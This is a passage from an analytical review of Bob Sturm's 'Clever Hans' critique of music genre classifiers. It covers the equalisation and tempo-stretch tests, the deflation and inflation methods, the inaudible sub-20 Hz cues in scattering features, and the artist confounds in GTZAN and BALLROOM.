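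Some of these versions were not close to the original. With most of the bands left in, AdaBFFs labelled the song disco, pop, reggae or rock, and SRCAM labelled it disco, jazz, pop or reggae. The remaining wrong labels apparently required removing at least half of the bands. Sturm listened to the versions with most bands left in and judged that nobody would confuse the genres as the systems did. That is easy to believe of a Western Swing song labelled reggae, but he did not run a listening test on the filtered versions to check it.

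He got similar results with Megadeth's "Symphony of Destruction", Bell Biv DeVoe's "Poison" and one of GTZAN's own blues excerpts. The study doesn't report how many excerpts he tried or how many filters failed to change the label, so it shows that such filters exist for several very different recordings, but not how common they are.

The way MFCCs work explains why a filter can have so large an effect. Suppose a band has energy e, and the filter multiplies it by g. The next step in the calculation is a logarithm, and

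log(g · e) = log g + log e.

The filter therefore adds the constant log g to that band in every window. The final step combines the bands with fixed weights, so each MFCC also shifts by a constant. This is exact only if the filter treats all frequencies within a band alike, and it does not hold if the filter silences the band completely. In AdaBFFs, the variance of each MFCC hardly changes, while its mean shifts by the same amount throughout the recording. If several means cross thresholds as a result, the votes of many of the 2,500 rules change at once.

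A studio engineer's equaliser has the same effect as Sturm's filters, so boosting the treble on an album shifts the average MFCCs of all its songs in a similar way. This is one possible cause of the album effect, and a classifier that has learned the shift can still score well on excerpts from the same collection.

Sturm thought the same problem affected other tasks. In *Evaluating music emotion recognition*, Sturm (2013) trained a version of SRCAM to tell happy songs from sad ones, using 116 songs that people had tagged happy and 49 tagged sad from a public collection of 502. The trained system's normalised accuracy was 65%. A program that labels every song happy gets 50%, but by his figures it would have had a higher F-score for happy than the trained system (0.83 against 0.79).

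He then retrained the system with two songs held out, the Jackson 5's "ABC" and "Lightning Crashes" by the rock band Live, and it labelled every segment of both correctly. He filtered both songs much as he had for the genre systems, to demonstrate that the usual evaluation cannot distinguish recognising emotion from responding to factors such as equalisation. This illustrates the problem, but two songs are too few to estimate its size.

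### Excerpts that the systems rated as typical

The third experiment started from the labels instead of the music. If a system has a good model of reggae, music it rates as very typical of reggae should sound like reggae to people.

To make music that was new to both systems, Sturm used the 1,198 short loops that come with GarageBand, Apple's program for making music at home. They include drum patterns, bass lines, guitar, banjo, piano, strings and sound effects, and together they cover the styles in GTZAN. He combined four loops at random, repeated each to fill 30 seconds, and ran both systems on the result. He kept a combination for AdaBFFs only if the system gave one label a probability above 0.999, and for SRCAM only if its confidence in one label was at least 1.7 times that in any other.

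About one random combination in five passed. The labels were very uneven. AdaBFFs labelled 25% of its combinations country, 23% rock and fewer than 1% pop, while SRCAM labelled 35% reggae, 20% classical and fewer than 1% country.

Sturm chose one excerpt per genre for each system, 20 in all, and ran a listening test:

1. The listener hears ten real excerpts from GTZAN, each about ten seconds long, and picks one of the ten genres for each. Any mistake ends the test.
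2. A listener who gets all ten right hears the ten excerpts selected with AdaBFFs and then the ten selected with SRCAM, and labels them in the same way.

The first part of the test screened out people who could not recognise the genres. The real excerpts included Vivaldi's "Summer", A Tribe Called Quest's "Award Tour" and Led Zeppelin's "The Crunge". Twenty people passed, so all of them labelled "The Crunge" as rock. The classifier AdaBFFs had labelled the same excerpt as disco in all ten rounds of cross-validation.

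On average, the 20 listeners chose the system's label for 1.85 of the 20 machine-selected excerpts, compared with 2 expected by chance. The best listener matched four labels, and two listeners matched none. Sturm found no significant difference between the two systems.

Some of the answers were far from random, though. SRCAM's reggae excerpt has a loud banjo in it, and 90% of the listeners called it country. AdaBFFs' rock excerpt has a walking acoustic bass, and 70% called it jazz. The listeners were using instruments as cues, and most of them disagreed with the systems on these two excerpts.

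The obvious objection is that four random loops do not make real music, and the listeners remarked that many of the excerpts sounded like several genres at once. Sturm considered using little-known real songs but rejected the idea, comparing it to asking Hans for the sum of every pair of digits. He argued that this would not test the horse's understanding of arithmetic, and that it is better to ask which sums make five.

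His comparison is good as long as right answers are available. Random combinations of loops may contain very little that anyone would call reggae, yet both systems have to return one of ten labels even when none fits. The experiment does show that a probability above 0.999 did not mean a listener would find the excerpt typical of its label. It does not show which cues the systems use on real recordings, since a classifier may use sensible criteria on familiar music and still give meaningless labels with high confidence to other sounds. The test also covers only one excerpt per genre for each system, so a different choice of 20 might have produced a few more matches.

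### Deflation and inflation

The filter experiment of 2012 covered a handful of excerpts. In *A simple method to determine if a music information retrieval system is a "horse"* (2014), Sturm extended the idea to whole datasets, to explain where a system's figure of merit comes from. The method has two directions. Deflation tries to bring the score down to the level of guessing, as follows:

1. Choose a kind of transformation that is irrelevant to the task, such as mild equalisation for genre.
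2. Run the trained system on the test recordings and find those it labels correctly.
3. Create one transformation of the chosen kind, for example one particular filter, and apply it to all of these recordings.
4. Run the system on the transformed versions.
5. Where the label is now wrong, put the transformed version into the test set in place of the original. Leave the other recordings as they were.
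6. Return to step 2 with a new transformation. Stop when the score is no better than chance, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Inflation uses the same steps to raise the score. The experimenter transforms the recordings that the system labels wrongly and keeps the versions it labels correctly, until the score is perfect.

The trained system, the labels and the performances stay the same, and only the transformation of the audio varies. If the system can score anywhere between chance and 100% on the same performances, its original score cannot measure how well it recognises their rhythm, harmony or instruments. Sturm compared the method to the controlled experiments on Clever Hans. He applied it to three state-of-the-art systems in two experiments and concluded that they achieved excellent figures of merit "in spite of not using musical knowledge". He later described the method to colleagues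 as a "sanity test" for a system.

Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016), in *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, examined classifiers trained on six sets of features from GTZAN. A draft of the paper, still present as text in the published PDF, describes the steps of deflation and reports results for 30 rounds of filtering. The error rate rose from 22% to 78% with features based on MFCCs, and from 21% to 68% with the simplest scattering features, which also describe little more than the short-term spectrum. The four more elaborate feature sets started with error rates between 12% and 16% and ended between 36% and 44%. Guessing among ten labels gives an error rate of 90%, so all six still performed better than chance after the last round.

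All six classifiers were of the same type and were tested with the same kind of filters, yet some lost far more performance than others. From these differences, the draft concludes that the more elaborate features capture something besides the short-term spectrum, though what they capture need not be musical.

### Whether equalisation is irrelevant to genre

Deflation depends on first choosing an irrelevant transformation, and a critic can dispute whether filtering is irrelevant to genre. A filter changes the spectrum, which partly determines timbre, the quality that distinguishes a banjo from a flute playing the same note. Timbre matters for genre, since distorted guitars are a good reason to call something metal, so perhaps a system ought to respond to filtering.

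In the 2012 study, Sturm granted that nobody should be surprised when systems built on the spectrum react to changes in it. He was puzzled by how such sensitive systems could score so well. His 2013 paper adds that a system need not decide in the same way as people, but must use criteria relevant to genre, "not aspects correlated somehow with labels in some dataset". A system that identified instruments would be using timbre in a relevant way, and a mild filter should rarely disturb it, since a banjo with less treble is still a banjo. The objection that spectral systems will naturally react to filtering has more force for the versions of the Bob Wills song with half the bands missing, where an instrument may have become hard to hear.

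A system could also fall between these two. It might detect disco's hi-hat from the energy in a few high bands, so that removing those bands would hide the hi-hat from the system even if a listener could still hear it. Such a system would be fragile but not a horse, because it would rely on a relevant cue and measure it badly. Equalisation alone cannot distinguish the two, because both fail.

Calling a system a horse also requires evidence that it benefits from a confound in the dataset. There is some evidence of this for SRCAM, whose score on GTZAN fell by 22 points when Sturm kept artists from appearing in both the training and test sets. The drop is consistent with SRCAM having learned traits of particular artists or productions, although the artist filter has its own complications. The evidence that AdaBFFs is a horse is weaker because it was not among the five systems in that experiment.

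### Searching for the worst filter

In deflation, once a filter makes the system misclassify a recording, the filtered version stays in the test set. A recording that the system still classifies correctly goes into the next round in its original form. The final error rate is therefore the share of recordings that the system gets wrong either in the original or under at least one of the filters, not the error rate to expect from a typical filter.

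The gap between the two can be large. In the draft results, the first of the 30 steps is the unfiltered test, which leaves 29 filters. The share of correct labels with MFCCs fell from 78% to about 22%. If all recordings were equally fragile, each filter would have had to cause errors in only about 4% of the recordings that were still correct, because

0.78 × (1 − 0.043)²⁹ ≈ 0.22.

For the most robust feature set, the corresponding figure is about 1% per filter. By the same arithmetic, a system that started at 100% and lost 1% of its remaining correct answers each round would do no better than guessing after about 230 rounds. These are only rough averages because some recordings are more fragile than others, but a system can score near chance after many rounds even if it withstands most individual filters.

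Inflation is open to the same objection. A program that picks one of ten labels at random whenever the sound changes would have a one in ten chance of being right with each new filter. If the experimenter kept every correct result, fewer than 1% of the recordings would still be wrong after 44 rounds (0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01). A perfect score after inflation shows that a system can reach that score without any knowledge of genre, but not how it got its original score.

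Sturm's replies in the 2012 study do not address this objection. A defender could argue that the search is fair because a system that recognised genre would keep doing so under every mild filter, and the search only looks for exceptions. That is reasonable, but this test is much stricter than Pfungst's. Hans failed when he could not see the questioner, and Pfungst did not have to try many ways of blocking the horse's view to find one that made him fail.

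Experimenters can make the result more informative by reporting the number of rounds and the accuracy under a single filter applied to every recording. They can also control how strong the filters are. In the draft, Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues set the average reduction in level to fixed values between 0.5 and 9 decibels, and repeated the 30 rounds ten times at each value for the disco and metal labels. A reduction of 3 decibels halves the energy. They controlled the strength because an occasional destructive filter, such as one that removes all the low frequencies, could otherwise dominate the result. The classifiers that rely on the short-term spectrum again deteriorated quickly as the filters got stronger, while the others deteriorated less. So a few extreme filters do not explain the contrast between the feature sets.

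### Sound unlike the training data

A learned system may also fail because the test recordings differ from its training data. GTZAN consists mostly of commercial recordings, none of which has dozens of narrow bands cut out of its spectrum. A critic could say that the systems had no chance to learn that such gaps don't matter, and that adding filtered copies of the recordings to the training data would fix this.

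Sturm raised three objections to this proposal. Every recording has already passed through some filter, so it is hard to define an "unfiltered" original. Someone would have to decide which filters to include and how many. It is also unclear how the extra copies would help a system learn genre more completely.

The first two are practical difficulties, which developers can avoid by drawing filters at random during training. The third answer is better. Training on filtered copies would make spectral balance a less reliable cue, so the system would have to depend more on something else. That might be rhythm or instrumentation, but it might equally be another confound, such as loudness or dynamic compression (the narrowing of the gap between loud and quiet passages). Sturm lists both among the factors that datasets leave uncontrolled. The retrained system would pass the equalisation test, and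 the experimenter would need a different transformation to find out what it now relies on.

Such a failure matters more for music recorded by phone in a noisy room, where unusual spectra are common, than for studio recordings, where they are rare. In his 2014 review, Sturm wrote that a genre system can reach high accuracy by using factors confounded with genre, and that its performance "plummets" when that link is broken.

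A random filter alters dozens of frequency bands at once, so when a system fails, the experimenter still has to find out which of them mattered. Other transformations isolate one factor more cleanly. Qin and Lerch (2019), in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, shifted the pitch of recordings to test whether a genre network depends on tuning frequency, the reference pitch to which musicians tune their instruments. They treat tuning as irrelevant to genre and as a potential confound. A failure after a pitch shift points to a particular cue. Sturm and Flexer argue more generally that slight, irrelevant changes to the audio can reveal what a system relies on.

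## Scattering features: information below the range of hearing

In the equalisation tests, classifiers built on the more elaborate scattering features were more robust than those built on the plain spectrum. The best of them also had some of the highest accuracies ever reported on GTZAN. To find out what information these classifiers were using, Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues analysed the design of the features in 2016 and found that it included sound below the range of human hearing.

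### The scattering transform

MFCCs describe about 25 milliseconds of sound at a time. Averaging the spectrum over a longer stretch would blur the attacks of notes, vibrato and anything else that changes quickly. Andén and Mallat (2013), in *Deep Scattering Spectrum*, proposed features that average over much longer stretches (740 milliseconds for GTZAN) but first measure the fluctuations that the averaging would erase. The steps are as follows:

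1. Pass the recording through a bank of filters called wavelets, each of which keeps a narrow range of frequencies. There are eight to the octave.
2. Rectify the output of each filter. This discards the rapid oscillation and keeps its outline, which rises and falls with the strength of the sound in that band.
3. Average each outline over the long window. The results are the first-order coefficients, and they resemble the spectrum that underlies MFCCs.
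4. Pass each outline, before averaging, through a second bank of filters that separates its slow fluctuations from its fast ones. Rectify and average again to get the second-order coefficients.

If x is the recording, ψ(λ) is the filter centred on frequency λ, and ∗ means applying a filter, then

S₁(λ₁) = average of |x ∗ ψ(λ₁)|,

S₂(λ₁, λ₂) = average of | |x ∗ ψ(λ₁)| ∗ ψ(λ₂) |.

Repeating the fourth step gives third-order coefficients, and so on. The structure resembles a multilayer neural network, except that the designers fix all the filters in advance, so none are learned.

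The second bank measures modulation, or how the strength of a band changes over time. A tremolo six times a second gives a large second-order coefficient at 6 Hz. Andén and Mallat compare playing two notes, at 600 and 675 Hz, together and playing them one after the other. The first-order coefficients are nearly the same, because averaging over a long window removes the order of the notes. But when the notes are played together, they interfere and make the sound pulse 75 times a second, which gives a large second-order coefficient at 75 Hz that is absent when they are played separately.

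Andén and Mallat then divide each second-order coefficient by the first-order coefficient of the same band. If an equaliser multiplies the strength of a band by g, it multiplies both coefficients by g, and

(g · S₂) / (g · S₁) = S₂ / S₁.

Equalisation therefore barely changes the normalised second-order features, which probably explains much of the contrast in the deflation results. The protection is only partial because the full feature set still includes the first-order coefficients.

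On GTZAN, first-order coefficients gave an error rate of 19.1%, close to the 18.0% for MFCCs over the same duration. Adding the second order lowered it to 10.7%, and the best version reached 8.6%, compared with 9.4% for the best result with other features. But Andén and Mallat wrote that GTZAN's statistical problems meant it was "probably" not appropriate for evaluating further refinements.

### Twelve features below 20 Hz

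Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues began by reading the code that Andén and Mallat had published. They matched each feature to the filter that produces it and found that 12 of the 85 first-order features come from bands centred below 20 Hz, about the lowest frequency people can hear. When second-order features are included, 23 of the 747 features come from those bands.

Andén and Mallat included the low bands so that the filters would cover the whole frequency axis. With full coverage, the first step loses no information and the original signal can be recovered from the outputs. This requirement is mathematical and doesn't depend on what people can hear. Standard MFCCs use only filters centred on audible frequencies.

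The low bands of the first bank differ from slow modulation in the second. A 2 Hz component in the first bank is a slow swing of the recorded signal itself, which listeners cannot hear. A drum struck twice a second produces a 2 Hz fluctuation in the second bank, which listeners hear as rhythm.

The classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), can use all the features, audible or not. An SVM learns a boundary between two labels from the training examples closest to that boundary. Ten labels make 45 pairs, so the SVM makes 45 decisions about each feature vector and gives it the label chosen most often. Each half-minute excerpt yields 80 vectors, and the excerpt gets the most common label among them.

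The code shows only that the classifier could use inaudible sound. To find out whether it did, the authors made three interventions, changing one part of the experiment at a time: how they split the data, which classifier they trained, and what the test recordings contained.

### Changing the split

The first intervention tested whether GTZAN's known faults could explain the high scores. One split was random, with 75% of each label's excerpts for training and 25% for testing. The other was the fault-filtered split, which drops 70 repeated or distorted excerpts, uses 640 of the rest for training and 290 for testing, and puts no artist in both sets.

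All six feature sets that Andén and Mallat had tested scored 15 to 25 points lower on the fault-filtered split. First-order features fell from 79.2% to 55.0%, and first- and second-order features together fell from 88.0% to 66.5%. Shared artists and repeats had therefore raised the scores considerably, although part of the drop may come from training on fewer and less varied recordings. The lowest score was still over 50%, far above the 10% expected from guessing.

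The authors also compared the training data of the two splits using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most. The splits differed most clearly in the fourth combination, which involved the bands below 20 Hz. That combination accounts for only about 4% of the variation, and a difference in the data does not prove that a classifier uses it, but the result suggested examining those bands next.

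### Changing the classifier

An SVM combines all the features in every decision, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. The authors replaced it with a binary decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that each compare one feature with a threshold. Trees are usually less accurate, and with the random split these scored about 4 to 8 points lower than the SVMs. With the fault-filtered split, they fell by a further 27 to 35 points. Since two very different classifiers lost so much accuracy from the same change, the cause is more likely to be the data and the features than the SVM itself.

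A tree can also classify excerpts using very few features. The authors trained one tree on each of the 85 first-order features and found the largest differences between the splits in bands at or beyond the limits of hearing. They then trained a tree on only the 12 features from below 20 Hz. With the random split, it labelled 60.4% of the excerpts correctly, close to what Tzanetakis and Cook reported in 2002 for a system that used audible sound.

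This is the study's most striking result, because the tree had no access to melody, harmony, words or instruments. GTZAN's genre labels are clearly associated with something in the inaudible band. Much of the association seems to be tied to particular artists or repeated recordings, since the tree's accuracy fell to 22.5% on the fault-filtered split. That figure is uncertain, because Rodríguez-Algarra's doctoral thesis, *A Critical Look at the Music Classification Experiment Pipeline* (2020), gives 39.4% for the same test. Both figures are above chance and well below 60%, but they suggest different answers about how much the cue still helps when the artists are new.

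### Changing the sound

A tree restricted to the low bands has to use them, but an SVM with 85 or more features could rely on others. For the third intervention, the authors therefore tested the trained SVMs on filtered versions of the test recordings. The filter reduced everything below 20 Hz by at least 30 decibels, to a thousandth of its energy or less, and the authors checked that they could not hear any difference. The classifiers and the recorded musical performances stayed the same.

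The normalised accuracies, in percent, were:

| Features | Random split | Fault-filtered split | Random split, low band reduced | Fault-filtered split, low band reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel-scaled spectrum | 78.0 | 53.3 | 39.2 | 30.1 |
| First-order scattering | 79.2 | 55.0 | 31.6 | 22.4 |
| First and second order | 88.0 | 66.5 | 50.8 | 44.5 |
| Second order, with scattering across frequency | 87.2 | 68.5 | 62.4 | 55.1 |
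| The same, with adaptive filters | 85.6 | 68.6 | 64.8 | 44.5 |
| First to third order | 83.6 | 68.3 | 64.8 | 53.2 |

First-order features lost almost 48 points with the random split. The mel-scaled spectrum lost points too, because this version also has filters below 20 Hz. The more elaborate features lost less, but still at least 19 points.

Filtering and changing the split affected labels differently. With first-order features, recall for classical rose under the fault-filtered split but fell when the low band was reduced, while recall for country moved in the opposite direction in each case. For every feature set, doing both lowered the score more than doing either alone. The authors concluded that the systems benefit from the split and also exploit information below 20 Hz, and that these are distinct but related factors.

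### Doubts about the filtering test

A further experiment in the thesis complicates this conclusion. Rodríguez-Algarra filtered the training recordings as well as the test recordings, and most of the lost accuracy came back. With the random split, first-order features reached 73.6%, compared with 79.2% without filtering. First- and second-order features together reached 84.0%, compared with 88.0%.

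He suggests that the classifiers were still using the low bands. As with MFCCs, the filter shifts the features from those bands by the same amount in every recording, so any pattern that distinguished the labels is still there, at a lower level. But one would also see this result if the classifiers had learned to rely on audible bands and did not need the inaudible ones.

Another result from the same experiment makes it harder to rule out the second explanation. When he trained the classifiers on filtered recordings and tested them on the originals, first-order features scored only 30.4%, about as low as in the reverse case. The original recordings contain the inaudible cue at full strength, so a mismatch between training and test recordings is enough to cause this loss, even when no information is removed from the test recordings. An SVM of this type compares a new vector with stored training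 vectors by their overall distance, so moving 12 features far from their usual values can change its decisions even if those features contributed little to the correct answers.

The filtering test therefore shows that the SVMs are sensitive to the level of inaudible sound, which is a serious defect in a genre classifier. The tree shows that inaudible sound can predict GTZAN's labels. Together, these results make it likely that the SVMs gained something from the cue, but they don't show how many of the 79 points depended on it. A cleaner test would be to delete the 12 features, retrain the SVM and measure how much accuracy falls. The 2016 paper recommends changing the first filter bank so that it no longer captures these frequencies, but as a repair rather than a test.

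The filter was also less precise than its description suggests. It was a fifth-order Butterworth filter, a standard design that passes a fraction 1 / (1 + (c/f)¹⁰) of the energy at frequency f, where c is the frequency at which it halves the energy. A reduction of 30 decibels at 20 Hz requires (c/20)¹⁰ to be about 999, so c is about 40 Hz. If the authors applied the filter once, it also removed half the energy at 40 Hz, near the lowest note of a bass guitar, and more below that. They heard no difference, but a classifier might have responded to the loss of faint, audible bass.

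Finally, each score comes from a single split. The random split has only 250 test excerpts, so differences of a few points between feature sets mean little. Losses of 20 to 48 points are too large to dismiss as an effect of the small test set.

### Where the cue could come from

Nobody has identified the source of the cue, but there are several candidates. Turntable motors and warped records add slow vibrations, as do traffic and ventilation near a microphone. Engineers differ in whether they remove very low frequencies before a record is released. Analog-to-digital converters can add a small constant offset, which appears in the very lowest bands. Any of these could become a cue for genre if the excerpts under different labels came from different kinds of sources.

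One result in the thesis is consistent with an offset or something close to it. Rodríguez-Algarra ranked the features by how well they separated the labels in the trees. With features from scattering over time, the same five ranked highest whichever split he used, and two of them were the features closest to 0 Hz. This is only weak evidence for an offset, since slow vibrations would also reach the neighbouring bands.

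Results from a later study count against the simpler explanation that this information comes from the music itself, such as the extremely deep bass in some hip hop. Filtering out everything below 20 Hz reduced average recall for hip hop by only 5.5% of its previous value, the smallest loss of any label. The largest loss was for jazz, at 37.2%, although jazz has no obvious musical use for inaudible frequencies.

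### Measuring one confound at a time

That later study, *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions* (Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon, 2019), addresses a weakness of the artist filter that also affected the 2016 experiments. An artist filter changes both the training and the test recordings, so the researcher compares two different systems on two different tests.

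Their solution is to train each system once and test it under several conditions that differ only in the confound. This is easy for inaudible sound, because they can use the same test recordings with and without filtering. For artists, they take an ordinary test set and make a second version by removing every excerpt whose artist also appears in the training set.

The second version can easily end up empty. With only nine blues artists in GTZAN, a random training set will usually include them all. The authors developed a resampling scheme, the regulated bootstrap, to prevent this. It treats each label separately:

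1. Draw 100 excerpts at random from the label's 100, putting each one back before the next draw. Some come up more than once and others never. The drawn excerpts are for training, and the ones never drawn, about 37 on average, are for testing.
2. Count the test excerpts whose artists do not appear in the training set. If there are at least ten, keep the draw.
3. If there are fewer, pick artists at random and set all their excerpts aside until at least ten are reserved for testing. Draw the training excerpts again from the remainder, and repeat the check.

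In simulations, blues needed the third step 99.99% of the time, while disco, which has the most artists, needed it 0.11% of the time. The scheme also requires knowing each excerpt's artist. By 2019 all but 23 of GTZAN's excerpts had been identified, and the authors assumed that each of the 23 was by a different artist.

They drew 40 training sets and trained a system on each with every combination of 12 feature sets and eight learning algorithms, which made 3,840 systems. Four of the feature sets came from the scattering code and the other eight from a general audio library. They did not tune the systems, because they wanted a wide range of scores rather than high ones. They measured performance by mean recall, which is the same as normalised accuracy.

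### Results for artists and inaudible sound

Removing familiar artists from the test set lowered mean recall by 8.5 points on average. The smaller size of the reduced test sets could not alone explain this drop. Only 12.8% of the scores stayed level or rose when the familiar artists were removed, compared with about 54% when the same number of excerpts was removed at random.

The loss was roughly proportional to the original score. A straight line fitted to all the systems gives

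score without familiar artists = 0.712 × ordinary score + 0.034.

A system with an ordinary score of 50% should thus get about 39% on new artists. The line fits less well for the highest scores. The drop also varied widely between labels. Recall for blues fell by 19 points, more than half its value, while metal, classical and disco each lost less than a tenth of theirs.

The filter used to remove inaudible sound was much steeper than in 2016. It reduced everything below 19 Hz by 60 decibels and left frequencies above 20 Hz almost untouched, which removes the doubt about audible bass. Mean recall fell by 9.8 points on average, but the losses were very uneven. Systems with scattering features lost between 41% and 57% of their scores, depending on the feature set, while no other feature set lost more than 4%. We would expect this difference if the problem comes from the scattering features'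 own filters below 20 Hz. However, only the test recordings were filtered, as in 2016, so a mismatch with the training recordings could still account for some of the loss.

Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues ran both interventions on every system, so they could check whether the two confounds overlap. They compared the loss from both interventions together with the sum of the losses from each alone. The two were about equal for systems without scattering features, but the combined loss was smaller than the sum for systems with them. They interpret this smaller loss as overlap, which they find plausible because excerpts by one artist probably share recording conditions.

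That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison does not establish it. Suppose a system scores 60% and the two effects are unrelated. If removing familiar artists leaves 70% of any score and filtering leaves 50%, the separate losses are 18 and 30 points, or 48 in total. Doing both leaves 60 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21%, a loss of only 39 points. Effects that multiply will always seem to overlap when their losses are added, and the team's own results showed that the artist effect is closer to multiplying than to subtracting. Comparing ratios instead of differences would be fairer.

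Filtering out the inaudible sound also changed the ranking of methods more than removing familiar artists did. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.52 after filtering and 0.91 after removing familiar artists. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs that stay in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so about 76% of pairs kept their order after filtering and about 95% after removing familiar artists. With first- and second-order scattering features, naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, rose from second-to-last among the eight algorithms to first after filtering.

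The high figure for artists is more reassuring than Sturm's earlier experiment, in which an artist filter changed the ranking of several of the five systems. Sturm retrained his systems for each split. The 2019 study changed only the test, so it doesn't measure how shared artists affect what a system learns. The study acknowledges this limit and suggests extending the method to training. It also notes that the procedure can only measure a confound that somebody already suspects. Here, the suspicion came from reading the code and noticing where the lowest filters were.

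## Ballroom dance music: a rhythm classifier that follows tempo

A classifier is harder to fault for depending on tempo than on inaudible rumble. Rumble has no bearing on genre, whereas listeners notice tempo and dancers rely on it. In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm investigated whether a system with a high score on BALLROOM recognised rhythms, as the makers of the dataset had intended.

In 2013 Aggelos Pikrakis won the Latin genre task of the MIREX contest with a deep neural network, one with several layers between input and output, that got 77.6% of the labels right. The Latin recordings are not public, so Sturm adapted Pikrakis's code to train the same kind of system on BALLROOM, and called the result DeSPerF-BALLROOM. He merged the two waltz labels, which left seven labels, and used 492 recordings for training and 206 for testing. The system labelled 190 of the 206 correctly, or 92%, where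 random choice would get about 14%. Pikrakis, who designed the features, had also co-written the first examination of such a system, *A closer look at deep learning neural networks* (Sturm, Kereliuk and Pikrakis, 2014).

### How the features describe repetition

The system's inputs are spectral periodicity features, which describe how soon a recording repeats itself. The program computes them for segments of ten seconds. A new segment starts every second, so a half-minute recording has about 21 of them. For each segment, the steps are as follows:

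1. Every 5 milliseconds, compute 13 MFCCs from a frame of a tenth of a second. This gives a sequence of nearly 2,000 sets of coefficients, m(1), m(2) and so on.
2. Delay a copy of the sequence by l steps and measure how far it differs from the original where the two overlap: d(l) = √(Σ ‖m(i) − m(i + l)‖²) / (number of overlapping steps). Do this for every delay, or lag, from 1 to 800, which is up to four seconds.
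3. Smooth the curve d and take its second difference, which is positive where the curve dips and negative where it peaks. Call the result y.
4. Scale y to lie between 0 and 1 with x(l) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(y(l) − μ)/σ)), where μ is the mean of y over the 800 lags and σ is its standard deviation.

The 800 values of x are the features. A value near 1 marks a delay at which the music resembles itself.

In a waltz at 180 beats a minute, a beat lasts 60/180 = 0.333 seconds, or about 67 steps of 5 milliseconds. At lag 67, every beat in the delayed copy falls on the next beat of the original. The match is only partial, because the accented first beat of the bar falls on an unaccented second beat. Three beats last one second, so at lag 200 each bar falls on the next one and the match is much better. The curve therefore has small peaks at lags 67 and 133 and higher ones at 200, 400 and 600. Sturm shows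 such curves from one of BALLROOM's waltzes, with a short cycle of about 0.33 seconds and about a second between the highest peaks.

Suppose the band plays the same waltz more slowly, so that every note lasts 5% longer. The peaks at lags 67, 200 and 600 move to 70, 210 and 630, but the proportions between them, which reflect the rhythm, stay the same. The network has a separate set of weights for each lag, and nothing in its design connects lag 200 with lag 210. It could learn that the two curves show the same rhythm only from examples of that rhythm at many tempi, and BALLROOM has few such examples.

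### What the design rules out

Sturm worked out from the system's design that it could not be using harmony or melody and could make little use of which instruments were playing, which left timing. The MFCCs exclude very low and very high frequencies, so they may miss most of the energy of bass drums, cymbals and shakers. They are also too coarse to show chords or melodies. The second step then adds up the differences over all the coefficients, which hides where in the spectrum a change took place. As a result, a pattern that repeats every half second gives much the same curve whether a piano or a guitar plays it.

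Even the timing is incomplete, because the curve covers only four seconds. A four-beat bar of rumba at 104 beats a minute lasts 2.3 seconds, so the curve can show one repeat of the bar but not two. Many of the Cha cha recordings have a two-bar pattern, which lasts 3.9 seconds at 124 beats a minute and barely fits. Sturm is stricter and requires two repetitions to fit, which excludes one-bar patterns in four-beat time below 120 beats a minute.

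The classifier has five hidden layers and about 2.2 million weights. It labels each segment separately, and the recording gets the label that most of its segments received. Sturm switched off the half of the 500 units in the first hidden layer that had the smallest weights, and the system's scores stayed the same. They also didn't change when he smoothed out fluctuations in the feature curves faster than about ten cycles a second. Neither result shows what the other units respond to, but both suggest that a fairly coarse description of timing was enough to get BALLROOM's labels right.

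### Four ways to get the labels right

BALLROOM has 175 Waltz excerpts (with the two waltzes combined), 111 Cha cha, 98 Rumba, 86 each of Samba and Tango, 82 Quickstep and 60 Jive. A system can predict these labels in at least four ways: from rhythm, instruments, tempo, or statistics with no evident musical meaning.

Recognising the rhythmic patterns is harder than the names of the dances suggest. Dixon, Gouyon and Widmer gave a bar of three one-beat notes followed by two half-beat notes as typical of both Cha cha and Rumba. Sturm found this pattern in the Cha cha recordings, where other instruments often obscured it, and also in many of the Tango recordings. Some labels may not correspond to a single rhythm. *SAMBASET*, a 2019 paper on a collection of Brazilian samba recordings, describes BALLROOM's Samba class as a mixture of songs of different origins, only a few of which have Brazilian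 rhythms.

A classifier could also use instruments to identify labels other than Tango and Samba. Jive and Quickstep both have brass and tom-toms, but only Quickstep has woodwinds. Rumba and Waltz both have string orchestras, but Rumba also has chimes and congas. DeSPerF-BALLROOM is unlikely to use these cues because of its design, but other systems could.

Tempo is a good guide because the World DanceSport Federation prescribes a narrow range for each dance, and most of the recordings lie in or near it. Sturm gave a nearest-neighbour classifier the tempo of each recording and nothing else. It got many labels right but mixed up dances with similar tempi. He then doubled or halved the tempi under some of the labels, and the classifier did about as well as the deep network. The official ranges show why the second version works so much better:

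| Dance | Official tempo (beats a minute) | Sturm's factor | Range after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samba | 100–104 | ½ | 50–52 |
| Jive | 168–176 | ½ | 84–88 |
| Quickstep | 200–208 | ½ | 100–104 |
| Tango | 124–132 | 1 | 124–132 |
| Waltz | 84–90 | 2 | 168–180 |
| Viennese Waltz | 174–180 | 1 | 174–180 |
| Rumba | 100–108 | 2 | 200–216 |
| Cha cha | 120–128 | 2 | 240–256 |

Before the change, Samba's tempo range lies inside Rumba's, Cha cha overlaps with Tango, and Jive overlaps with Viennese Waltz. Afterwards only the two waltzes overlap, and they share a label. But the factor depends on the label, so Sturm had to know the correct label before adjusting a recording's tempo. The second version is therefore not a usable classifier, but it shows that a program could do very well on tempo if it had some other cue for when to double or halve it.

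Tempo may also help to explain the fourth route, in which Sturm got over 70% of the labels right using only three statistics of each feature curve. One was the number of times the curve crossed its midpoint, which is higher when the peaks are closer together. So even these three numbers could contain a rough measure of how fast the music repeats.

### Changing the pitch and the tempo

To separate these explanations, Sturm first altered the test recordings. He shifted their pitch without changing their speed, and stretched or squeezed them in time without changing their pitch. For each recording, he increased the change in steps of 1% until the system's label went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right. This is the same deflation and inflation method as before, but it alters tempo and pitch instead of equalisation.

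Even shifting the pitch by 16%, about two and a half semitones, had little effect, as expected from the design of the features. But stretching the recordings in time by at most 6% was enough to bring the system from 190 correct answers down to the level of guessing, and equally small stretches were enough to correct all 16 mistakes. A 5% stretch adds a second and a half to a half-minute recording.

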